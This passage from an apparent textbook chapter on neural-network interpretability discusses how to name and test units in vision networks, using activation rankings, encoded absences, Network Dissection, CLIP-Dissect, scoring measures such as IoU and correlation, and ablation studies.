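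Images in the middle of the ranking would matter less if the network relied only on a unit's strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether it does by setting each ResNet-50 channel to zero in turn. For every image, they measured how much the network's accuracy rose or fell, and did the same for its loss, a measure of how wrong its predicted probabilities are. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the images that activated the channel most.

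| Strongest images included | Share of the channel's total effect, all layers | Last group of layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% | 0.32% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 2% | 10.2% | 13.6% |
| 10% | 31.4% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 77.5% | 84.6% |

Each of the top 15 images has more than eight times the effect of an average image, so it makes sense to look at them first. But because there are so few, together they account for only about 0.25% of what the channel does. At least one popular automatic method names units from just 15 images, which leaves out nearly all of what a channel like this does.

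Lower-ranked images can also show something different from the top ones. Oikarinen and Weng divided each channel's activations into eight equal ranges between zero and the maximum, then counted which categories appeared in each. Channel 140 in the last group of layers responded to birds throughout, but the kinds of bird changed between ranges. The top images for channel 136 showed snow and skiing. At lower activations, the channel responded to dogs and similar animals, which the methods based on top images had missed.

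Oikarinen and Weng describe the whole range of a channel's activations as a weighted sum of several concepts, such as "snowmobile" and "ski". On new images, the activations predicted from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activations of ResNet-50 channels, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method they tested. A correlation of 0.38 still leaves most of the variation unexplained.

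Zhou and colleagues studied a feature whose strong and weak images belong to the same scene. The feature comes from a relative of the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that re-describes a layer's activations using a few active features from a large dictionary. Its strongest images prominently show a tennis ball. At lower activations, the ball is faint or missing, and the images show green, court-like surfaces with painted lines. Someone who saw only the strongest images would call it a tennis-ball feature and would be puzzled when it responded to an empty court. This is one hand-picked example, and an image generator made the images at each activation level, so the generator's biases may have influenced what they show.

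Looking at every image above some cut-off doesn't solve the problem. Higher activations are usually rarer, so most of the selected images will be only just above the cut-off. Zhou and colleagues point out that moving the cut-off slightly can then change which images are selected and what the feature appears to mean. It is better to take a few images from each activation range, as Oikarinen and Weng did. For d244, that would mean looking at some of the 82 deer between the two printed rows.

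### Ties at zero

The ReLU causes a different problem at the bottom of the ranking. Suppose a unit's sum is −0.1 everywhere in one picture and −6 everywhere in another. The ReLU turns both into zero, so the pictures tie, even though something in the second pushed the unit far down while the first only lacked anything to raise it. If 600 of 1,000 images tie at zero, the "nine lowest" are an arbitrary nine of those 600.

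Which nine appear depends on how the program breaks ties, and this can create a false pattern. Many sorting programs leave tied items in their original order. If a folder has 50 antlered deer followed by 50 antlerless ones, and a unit is zero on 80 of the 100, such a program will put nine antlerless deer last in a high-to-low sort, whatever the unit responds to. The odds worked out earlier for d244's bottom row assume that this didn't happen. Exact zeros are less common after average pooling, because one positive position out of 49 makes the mean positive. Still, a researcher should count the zeros and break any ties at random before interpreting a bottom row.

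Recording the values before the ReLU removes these ties and ranks the picture at −6 below the one at −0.1. In ResNet-18's last convolutional layer, the values to record are the sums after the shortcut is added. This ranking shows what suppresses the unit, but the rest of the network can't use the differences between negative values, because the ReLU sets them all to zero before the next layer.

### Units that respond to what is absent

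Suppression matters because a unit can carry information about something that isn't in the picture. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, call this an encoded absence. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation:

$$f([x, C=1]) < f([x, C=0])$$

Here $x$ is the rest of the image, and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. The definition is causal, so the concept itself must lower the unit's activation. It isn't enough for the unit to be inactive on pictures of the concept.

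A network can build such a unit by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept with something else that raises the activation when the concept is missing. Hesse and colleagues use the example of telling an Irish setter from other dogs, such as a Sussex spaniel. Suppose a unit computes 2 times "reddish-brown coat" minus 3 times "spaniel snout" (the numbers are invented).

| Picture | Coat | Snout | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
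|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irish setter | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sussex spaniel | 2 | 3 | −5 | 0 |

The top images for this unit would all be setters, and nothing in them would suggest that spaniel snouts matter. After the ReLU, images of spaniels and beaches tie at the bottom, so only the values before the ReLU distinguish them.

Hesse and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to separate images containing a green pixel from images without one. The "no green" output learned a positive weight on a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight on one that responded to green. The patches that most activated this output contained no green, which appeared only among the patches that activated it least.

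They then tested networks trained on ImageNet. For each channel in the last layer before the scores, they took the 100 most activating images and pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each. In ResNet-50, the average activation was 0.18 without a patch and 0.16 with a random one. A patch chosen because it activated the channel least lowered the average to 0.03. In VGG19, an older network, the figures were 2.98, 2.68 and 0.94. Any pasted square disturbs a picture, but the results with random patches show that this explains little of the drop.

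The evidence was weaker for a third network, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches instead of sliding filters across it. Pasting in the least activating image patches also lowered the activation most, but pasting in even the most activating ones lowered it slightly, so pasting may not be a good test of this network.

This experiment shows that many channels have patterns that suppress them, but not what to call those patterns. Hesse and colleagues noticed that features of one dog breed often suppressed channels important for a similar breed, as when features of Leonbergers suppressed a Border Collie channel. That makes sense for a network that has to separate many similar breeds. But they judged this by looking at the patches, and a name based on the lowest-ranked patches is open to the same doubts as a name based on the highest-ranked ones.

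Overlooking an absence can matter in practice. In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions using pictures in which every benign lesion, but no malignant one, had a colourful patch beside it. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". The corrected network did well on pictures without patches, but when malignant lesions had patches it recognised only 17% of them. It had apparently learned that a *missing* patch meant "malignant". Also discouraging it from relying on the missing patch raised the figure to 43%, but some of the bias remained.

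A unit with a positive weight from "deer-like body" and a negative weight from "antler" would be most active on antlerless deer. It would have sorted the 100 deer as well as an antler unit, but someone looking at the top row would probably have named it "doe".

### Do low-ranked images improve an explanation?

Borowski and colleagues found that adding images from the bottom of the ranking tended to help people predict a unit's response. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a much larger scale, using the AI model GPT-5.6-Terra in place of human participants. They gave the model evidence about a feature and asked it to pick which of two new photographs activated that feature more. The two photographs were similar overall but differed strongly on the feature, which made the test harder than choosing between random images. They tested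 1,000 features, with five pairs per feature, for each combination of four image collections and two networks.

On a collection of images of North American birds, with features from the DINOv3 network, a written description of the feature gave 62.8% accuracy. The top images gave 66.3%, and adding bottom images raised this to 73.0%. Adding bottom images raised accuracy in all eight combinations, by 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

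Bottom-ranked images can be useful even when they are tied and don't suppress the feature. Gu and colleagues studied sparse-autoencoder features and kept only those that were active on a small share of images, so most of the collection would have tied at or near zero. But if the top images all show birds with pale tails, a bird with a dark tail helps rule out "bird" and "tail" as the concept, even if its activation is zero. That would also explain why the gain was smallest on ImageNet, where a bottom image could be a teapot and rule out very little. For d244, nine antlerless deer would likewise be a far more informative bottom row than nine teapots.

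Gu and colleagues also turned features up or down inside the network and used a decoder, a program that converts the network's internal values back into a picture, to show the effect. For one feature, the highest- and lowest-ranked images suggested pale tail feathers, but the feature could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to whether the bird was flying. Turning the feature up made the tail whiter, which suggested it was responding to colour.

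Adding these edited pictures to the top and bottom images improved accuracy in seven of the eight combinations, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 points. In the eighth, accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The gains may be small partly because the edits were unreliable. When Gu and colleagues fed the edited pictures back into the network, the feature's activation had moved in the intended direction only 64% of the time. All of these results come from an AI model judging sparse-autoencoder features in vision transformers, so the gains may differ in size when people judge single channels of a ResNet.

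## How is the match between a unit and a concept scored?

Looking at both ends of a ranking can suggest a name for a unit. To measure how well the name fits, researchers need labels showing which images contain the concept and a score that compares those labels with the unit's activations. The choice of score matters because the same unit can get 0.98 on one measure and 0.05 on another.

Suppose a probing set has 10,000 photographs, 200 of them with antlers. A unit is strongly active on 100 photographs, and 90 of those show antlers. For the label "antlers", precision is 90/100, or 0.90, and recall is 90/200, or 0.45. *Intersection over union*, or IoU, counts both kinds of mistake in one number. It divides the photographs that have antlers and activate the unit by the photographs that do either:

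$$\text{IoU}=\frac{90}{100+200-90}\approx 0.43$$

Someone else proposes the label "antlers or branches". It fits 2,000 of the photographs, including 98 of the 100 that activate the unit.

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antlers | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Antlers or branches | 0.98 | 0.049 | 0.049 |

"Antlers or branches" fits the top images better than "antlers" does, because it covers eight of the ten that "antlers" misses. But 1,902 other photographs show antlers or branches and don't activate the unit. None of them is among the top images, so a score must include the rest of the collection to reveal the problem.

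### Network Dissection

The example treats each photograph as a whole, but a convolutional unit also has a value at every position in the picture. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used those positions to check whether a unit is active in the right place. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect images with labelled regions. Their collection, Broden, merges several existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. One pixel can have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
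2. Run every image through the network and record the unit's feature map.
3. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the unit's values exceed, counting every position in every image.
4. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between grid points smoothly.
5. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold.
6. Compare the marked pixels with the labelled region for each concept, and calculate the IoU.
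7. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

In symbols, the score of unit $k$ for concept $c$ is:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

Here $M_k(x)$ is the set of marked pixels in image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with the concept. Giving each unit its own threshold makes units comparable even if one unit's values reach 5 and another's reach 500. The sums run over the whole collection, so a close-up that fills the frame affects the score more than a small object in the distance.

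Outlining objects by hand takes a lot of work. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-drawn outlines with a segmentation model, a program that labels every pixel of a new image. This let them score 1,825 concepts. They also raised the share of values above the threshold from 0.5% to 1%. But the segmentation model still has to be trained on outlined examples, so neither version can be used to identify an antler unit if nobody has outlined antlers.

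The 2020 study examined a VGG-16 network, an older and simpler design than ResNet, trained on scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 93 different concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 objects but slightly more parts (25).

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the last convolutional layers of several network designs. ResNet had units matching the most concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes matched more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, possibly because a scene contains many objects. Tripling the units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 produced many more matched concepts, but increasing them further to 1,024 or 2,048 added few.

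### Is 0.04 too low?

An IoU of 0.04 is a very loose match. If the marked area and the labelled area are the same size, less than 8% of the marked pixels are on the concept. "Antlers or branches" would pass this cut-off with its score of 0.049, although that score counts whole images instead of pixels. Even good units score well below 1. The 30 selected units that Bau and colleagues display on the project's website score from 0.058 to 0.293.

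A unit can track a concept perfectly and still have a low pixel score. Each position in ResNet-18's last grid corresponds to a square of the photograph that is much wider than an antler. If antlers fill a fifth of the area that a unit marks, its IoU can't exceed 0.2, even if the unit responds to every antler and nothing else. The threshold also limits the score. When a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 12.5% of them, the IoU can't exceed 0.04, even if every marked pixel is on the concept. A unit that tracked a large concept such as sky perfectly might therefore fail.

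The cut-off is also well above chance. For a concept that covers 1% of the pixels, a unit that marked pixels at random would score about 0.003. A unit can be fairly good at telling whether a photograph contains an airplane and still mark the wrong pixels around it. The airplane unit has a balanced accuracy of 85.6% on whole photographs, but its IoU is only 0.09.

Bau and colleagues respond to the worry about the cut-off by pointing out that changing it alters how many units count as detectors but not the ranking of the networks. This is a good defence of the comparison between networks, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether a single unit's name is right.

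Gale and colleagues used 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which were of buses, to test the units that Network Dissection had matched to "bus" in one layer of each of three networks.

| Network | Units matched to "bus" | Buses among each unit's top 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 7 | 8 to 53 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 17 | 0 to 41 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on ImageNet | 25 | 0 to 58 |

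In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the unit with the highest IoU for "bus", 0.11, had no images labeled as buses among its top 100. ImageNet gives each photograph only one label, so some of those images may have had a bus in the background. A single layer had 25 "bus" units, all of which were more active on buses than on other things, on average. But with so many "bus" units, most of them with few buses among their top images, calling a unit a "bus" unit often seems to mean only that it responds to something that buses have.

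Bau and colleagues had also asked people to judge the names. Raters saw 15 of a unit's top images, with the active regions highlighted, and said whether the name described most of them. They first identified the interpretable units, those for which they accepted a description written by a person, and then judged Network Dissection's names for those units. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, where 194 of the 256 units were interpretable, raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's names. A second group of raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden has few words for the simple patterns found there. Since the raters saw only top images, they were judging precision and would probably have accepted "antlers or branches" as well.

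### Names without outlined regions

Two later methods don't need outlines. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, which writes a short description of each unit. For each of about 20,000 units, the researchers showed three people the top 15 images, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. They then trained a captioning model on these descriptions so that it could describe the top images of new units.

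The most likely caption is often a vague one, because people use phrases like "similar colour patterns" for all sorts of units. MILAN therefore gives each candidate description $d$ a score that penalises common phrases:

$$\text{score}(d)=\log p(d\mid E)-\lambda\log p(d)$$

Here $p(d\mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would write $d$ after seeing the unit's top regions $E$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that they would write it regardless of the unit. The number $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. MILAN can produce descriptions that no fixed list would contain, such as one for a unit that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone.

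Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on networks it had not been trained on by measuring how similar its descriptions were to people's. On an ImageNet-trained ResNet, MILAN scored 0.35 and Network Dissection 0.25, where 1 would be a perfect match. MILAN also described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it left out the cupcakes when describing a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes. A bigger problem is that the people who wrote the reference descriptions had seen only 15 images per unit, so even perfect agreement with them would not measure recall.

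Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, used a model called CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, and the lists are similar when the text fits the image. CLIP-Dissect has three steps:

1. Use CLIP to calculate how well each word on a list fits each image in the probing set.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each image.
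3. Choose the word whose pattern of scores across the images best matches the unit's pattern of activations.

The list can contain any words, and Oikarinen and Weng used the 20,000 most common in English. Testing a new concept such as "antler" only requires adding the word to the list. The method is also fast, naming every unit in five layers of ResNet-50 in four minutes.

Oikarinen and Weng measured CLIP-Dissect's accuracy on output units, because the correct name of an output unit is the name of its category. They took a ResNet-18 trained on scenes and tested the 267 output units whose categories were among Broden's concepts. Even though training had given each of these units a definite meaning and the correct name was on the list, CLIP-Dissect chose exactly that name for only 58% of them, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. Some of the wrong names may have been close to correct.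 Hidden units have no correct name to compare with, so Oikarinen and Weng judged the descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and found a good match for 65.5% of them.

CLIP-Dissect always picks the best-matching word on its list, even for a unit that has no clear meaning, so its output is best treated as a hypothesis that still needs testing on labelled images.

### Two error rates that are easy to confuse

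Concept induction, the method that gave the "snowy mountain" unit its name, uses a large hierarchy of concepts instead of a word list. The program receives a set of images that activate a unit and a set that do not, and proposes labels that distinguish the first set from the second (*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, 2024). These labels tended to have high recall. In *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels*, Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler (2024) examined how often the units also responded to images that did not show the labeled concept.

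They studied 64 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on scenes. For each label, they collected pictures from Google Images and measured the share of pictures *without* the concept that still activated the unit, using four cut-offs. They call this share the error margin. They then repeated the measurement on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection of labelled scenes, after paying people to add missing labels. The results for two units look like this ("central reservation" is the strip between the two sides of a main road):

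| Cut-off (share of the unit's maximum) | "Central reservation", Google | "Central reservation", ADE20K | "Buffet", Google | "Buffet", ADE20K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 85.0% | 44.9% | 32.7% | 40.1% |
| Above 20% | 58.0% | 34.3% | 12.4% | 25.8% |
| Above 40% | 19.7% | 14.9% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| Above 60% | 2.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% | 1.8% |

The "central reservation" unit was active on 95.5% of pictures of central reservations, but also on 85% of other pictures, so the first figure alone is not enough to show a good match. Raising the cut-off removes many of these false matches, though it must also lose some correct ones. Combining units also helped. One "skyscraper" unit was active on 99% of skyscraper pictures and 55% of others. When Dalal and colleagues required three such units to be active together, they were all active on 95% of skyscraper pictures and 29% of others.

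The researchers hoped that the Google error margins would also be upper limits for new photographs. The ADE20K figure was significantly lower than the Google figure in 72 of 132 comparisons, which covered 33 labels at four cut-offs each. For "buffet", it was higher at every cut-off.

A more serious problem is that Dalal and colleagues misinterpret the error margin. They say that if the "buffet" unit passes the 20% cut-off, the network has detected a buffet, and that this detection is wrong in at most about 12.4% of cases. But 12.4% is the share of pictures without a buffet that pass the cut-off. The chance that a detection is wrong is the share of *passing* pictures that have no buffet, which depends on how common buffets are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show a buffet and all 100 pass. About 1,225 of the other 9,900 would also pass, so a detection would be wrong about 92% of the time.

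### The Monarch butterfly unit

A dispute about a unit in AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, arises from the same two error rates. Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, including 1,241 of Monarch butterflies. They then recorded the activations of thousands of units, including fc6.1199, which is in a layer after the convolutional ones.

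Under an earlier convention, a unit counts as an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images show the same kind of object. Unit fc6.1199 qualifies, because 59 of its top 60 images show Monarch butterflies, a precision of 0.98. But those 59 are fewer than 5% of all the Monarch images. The rest are spread over the whole range of activations, and 72 of them don't activate the unit at all.

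A lower cut-off catches more butterflies but lets in other pictures. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

$$\text{informedness}=\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1$$

Specificity is the share of other pictures that stay below the cut-off, so informedness is the share of Monarch pictures above it minus the share of other pictures above it. A unit that doesn't separate the two groups scores 0, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1. Unit fc6.1199 scored 0.82 at its best cut-off, but Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above that cut-off were not Monarch butterflies.

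Their other figures imply a slightly lower share of wrong detections. Because 72 butterflies have an activation of zero, at most 94.2% of butterflies, or 1,169, can pass. With an informedness of 0.82, at most 12.2% of the other photographs pass, or about 88,000. At most 98.7% of detections are therefore wrong. A unit can thus pass no more than about one in eight of the wrong pictures and still have nearly all of its detections wrong.

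The 99% figure sounds worse than it is, because Monarch butterflies are rare in this collection, at about one photograph in 580. If a unit detected every butterfly and wrongly passed just 5% of the other photographs, it would still make about 36,000 errors, and about 97% of its detections would be wrong. For even half of its detections to be right, it could pass no more than 0.17% of the other photographs. The unit does carry information about butterflies, since a butterfly is at least seven times as likely to pass the cut-off as another photograph.

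This reply doesn't justify the name "Monarch butterfly detector", though. With a strict cut-off, the unit misses 95% of the butterflies, and with a loose one, tens of thousands of other pictures pass. Gale and colleagues looked for units that avoid this trade-off and found none. The best unit they found, in the next layer, also responded to Monarch butterflies. Its precision was 0.97, but at least one photograph of something else activated it more strongly than 92% of the butterflies did. They accept that what to call a "detector" is partly a matter of terminology. Their suggestion that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown features that are more common in Monarch butterflies than in other categories seems right, given these numbers.

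The deer study has a similar base-rate problem, because half of the 100 deer had antlers. Suppose d244 passed 80% of the pictures with antlers and 10% of those without. Its precision on the deer would be 89%. At the same rates, it would pass 160 of the 200 photographs with antlers in the first example and 980 of the 9,800 without, so its precision would be 14%.

Comparing averages can mislead as well. Another popular measure takes the unit's mean activation on one category, $\mu_A$, and its mean on everything else, $\mu_{\neg A}$:

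$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_A-\mu_{\neg A}}{\mu_A+\mu_{\neg A}}$$

One AlexNet unit scored 0.94 out of a possible 1 for a category, but only 11 of its top 100 images belonged to that category. Gale and colleagues point out that a unit could score a perfect 1 by responding to only one picture of a category, because its mean activation would be tiny for that category and zero for everything else.

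### Testing the scores themselves

With so many measures in use, Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 of them to see which can tell a good label from a bad one. They start with a label that fits a unit and damage it in two ways:

- In the *missing labels test*, they remove the label from a random half of the images that have it. This imitates a name that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a unit that responds to all cats.
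- In the *extra labels test*, they add the label to random images until twice as many have it. This imitates a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs.

A sensible score should fall both times. The table shows the average results for the antler unit from the first example. It also includes accuracy, the share of all images on which the label and the unit agree.

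| Label | Images labelled | Precision | Recall | IoU | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antlers | 200 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 98.8% |
| Half the labels removed | 100 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 98.9% |
| Labels doubled at random | 400 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 96.8% |

IoU is the only score that falls clearly both when half of the correct labels are removed and when 200 wrong labels are added. Removing the correct labels leaves recall unchanged and slightly raises accuracy, while adding the wrong ones leaves precision unchanged.

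Oikarinen and colleagues ran both tests on real units from vision and language networks and on idealised units that match a concept perfectly. A measure passed if its score fell for more than 90% of the units in every version. Precision (which their paper calls "recall", because it swaps the two names) did not fall for any unit in the extra labels test.

Five measures passed:

- *IoU*.
- *F1*, which combines precision and recall in a slightly different way. It equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.
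- *Correlation* between the unit's activations and the labels. It uses the activations themselves, so there is no need to choose a cut-off.
- *Cosine similarity*, which is like correlation but skips the step of subtracting each list's average.
- *AUPRC*, the area under the precision–recall curve. It is useful when the labels are graded, for example when a model estimates how likely each image is to contain antlers, because it takes account of every possible cut-off on that estimate.

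The rest mostly failed because they handle rare concepts badly. For example, a unit might be active on only 10 of 100,000 images, with all 10 showing the concept. If five of the ten labels are removed, IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. Balanced accuracy, the measure behind the airplane unit's 85.6%, drops only from 1 to 0.99997, because all five images that are still labelled activate the unit and 99,990 of the 99,995 unlabelled images don't. The difference between mean activations fails for much the same reason. Removing labels at random barely changes the mean activation of the images that keep them, and the five active images that lose their labels barely change the mean of the 99,995 unlabelled images.

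This problem mostly goes away when a concept is present in a large share of the images. In the extra labels test on idealised units, every measure except precision passed when the unit was active on more than 10% of the images. Precision still failed because it ignores images that don't activate the unit.

Even a good measure can fail on a badly chosen sample. To save effort, some researchers calculate the correlation on a sample of half top-ranked and half random images. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this with 25 of each, the score fell for only about 60% of real units in the extra labels test. The wrong labels are spread thinly over a large collection, so 25 random images often include none of them.

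Tests that use generated images have the opposite weakness. A researcher might generate 50 pictures of antlers and compare them with random photographs that are all labeled antler-free. Some of those photographs may contain antlers, which would make the labels incomplete. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using the generated pictures to measure how many images of the concept activate the unit, using real photographs to measure precision, and combining the two in an F1 score.

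They also compared the measures on units whose correct names were known, most of them output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a name and checked whether the correct pairings scored highest. A perfect result is 1, and guessing gives about 0.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 0.84 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.67 |

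Correlation is probably a better score than IoU, because IoU requires sorting activations into "active" and "not active", which discards information, and no single cut-off suits every unit. Cosine similarity is also flawed, because adding the same amount to all of a unit's activations can change the score. For a unit like d244, correlation over a large and varied set of labelled photographs would be a good first choice, with precision and recall reported alongside it to show which kind of error the unit makes.

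Oikarinen and colleagues describe their tests as a minimum requirement, and a measure that passes both can still give the wrong name a higher score than the right one. Their tests damage labels at random, but the wrong names people propose usually fit many of the same images as the right name. If nearly every picture with antlers also shows a thick neck, "thick neck" will score almost as well as "antlers" on all five measures.

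## Does the network use the unit as the concept?

Suppose that a unit in ResNet-18 had a correlation of exactly 1 with the presence of antlers. The network might still make no use of it. The last layer computes the score $s_c$ for each category from the 512 activations $a_k$:

$$s_c = b_c+\sum_k w_{c,k}\,a_k$$

Here $w_{c,k}$ is the weight of unit $k$ in the score for category $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Setting unit $k$ to zero changes the score for $c$ by $-w_{c,k}\,a_k$. If the unit has the same weight for all 1,000 categories, it shifts every score equally and has no effect on the probabilities, even if it tracks antlers well.

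*Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) describes units that track speckle, a grainy kind of noise, in an image-reconstruction network. Undoing the effect of the noise on 36 of these units did not improve the reconstructed image.

The standard test for use is *ablation*. A researcher sets the unit's activation to zero on every image and compares the network's accuracy with and without the unit. If the network uses the unit as its concept of an antler, accuracy should fall on categories that depend on antlers or similar horns and stay about the same on all the others. The other categories matter because removing a unit that the network needs for everything would also lower accuracy on horned animals. A unit that passed would have the functional role that Freiesleben requires.

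### Removing units from a scene classifier

Bau and colleagues ran this test on the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of their scene network. They removed each unit in turn, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell each kind of scene from all the others. For each scene, this gave them a ranking of the units by importance. They made the ranking on training photographs and then removed whole groups of units, using separate photographs to measure the effect. The results for "ski resort" were:

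| Units removed | Balanced accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 scenes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The drop from 81.4% to 53.5% understates how much worse the network became at recognising ski resorts, because balanced accuracy gives half its weight to the other scenes. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, the share of ski resorts it recognised fell from about 63% to about 7%.

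The other scenes showed the same pattern. On average, removing the 20 most important units for a scene lowered its balanced accuracy to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 units lowered it by just 3.6 points. So the network recognizes any one scene mostly through a small group of units in this layer.

These groups must overlap. The 365 groups of 20 have 7,300 places for 512 units, so the average unit is among the top 20 for about 14 scenes. Bau and colleagues also found that units ranking in the top four for many scenes tended to have higher IoU scores with a labelled concept than units that mattered to one scene or none. One plausible reason is that a property like snow helps to identify many scenes, so training favours a unit that responds to snow wherever it appears. A unit that matters to only one scene can respond to any odd mixture of properties that happens to distinguish that scene.

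The four units most important for recognizing ski resorts matched "snow", "mountain", "house" and "tree", all things a ski resort is likely to contain. But the ablation doesn't confirm those names. If the "snow" unit really responded to any large white area, removing it would hurt recognition of ski resorts just as much. It would be more informative to check whether all the scenes the network recognizes less well without the unit have snow in common.

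### Average damage and concentrated damage

Ablation had already caused a dispute two years earlier. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether units that respond mainly to one category matter more than others. They calculated the selectivity measure described earlier for each unit, using the category it responded to most strongly, then removed units one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss rose.

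A unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between the two was 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, though early layers accounted for most of this. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more harm than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that trying to understand networks through such units "may be misleading". They added that the result might not apply to units selective for features, such as antlers, because they had tested only selectivity for categories.

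Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018). They confirmed that removing one unit barely changes overall accuracy, but they also measured accuracy on each category separately. In an AlexNet they had trained on 365 kinds of scene, one unit responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Averaged over 365 categories, those two drops lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" category by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points.

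The largest of 365 drops will often look impressive by luck alone. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues removed random directions, which did less damage to the worst-hit categories than removing single units did. Removing more selective units also tended to do more damage to the worst-hit category. Given a unit's matches with labelled concepts, a simple program correctly predicted which of the 365 categories removing the unit would damage most for 39% of units in networks it had not been trained on.

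The pattern of damage supports the name "bed" better than top images could, because the most affected scenes are places where people sleep. Some doubt remains, since bedrooms and youth hostels also share pillows, blankets and bedside lamps.

### Could the network do without selective units?

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, objected that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned to rely on it. The result can't show whether the network needed to learn such a unit in the first place. They therefore changed the training itself, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises:

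$$\text{loss}=\text{classification error}-\alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

$\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selective units, and a positive $\alpha$ rewards them.

Penalising selectivity did surprisingly little harm to accuracy. A moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. When selectivity fell to 0.12, accuracy was still no worse than in the ordinary network. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of 20. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength tested. At the strongest setting, the ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%.

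Selectivity could have moved from single units into combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for this by searching for the most selective weighted combination they could find. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had not simply moved into combinations.

These studies disagree largely because they measured different things. Morcos and colleagues measured how removing a unit affects average accuracy across all categories, while Zhou and colleagues measured how it affects the categories that are hurt most. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks could be trained to rely less on specialized units. Removing a specialized unit can badly hurt a few categories while barely changing the average, even if the network could have been trained to work without that unit, so all three results can be true. For an antler unit, the relevant measurement is the one by Zhou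 and colleagues, because antlers matter to only a few categories. The results of Leavitt and Morcos are a reason not to assume that a network will have an antler unit, but they don't show that an existing one is unused.

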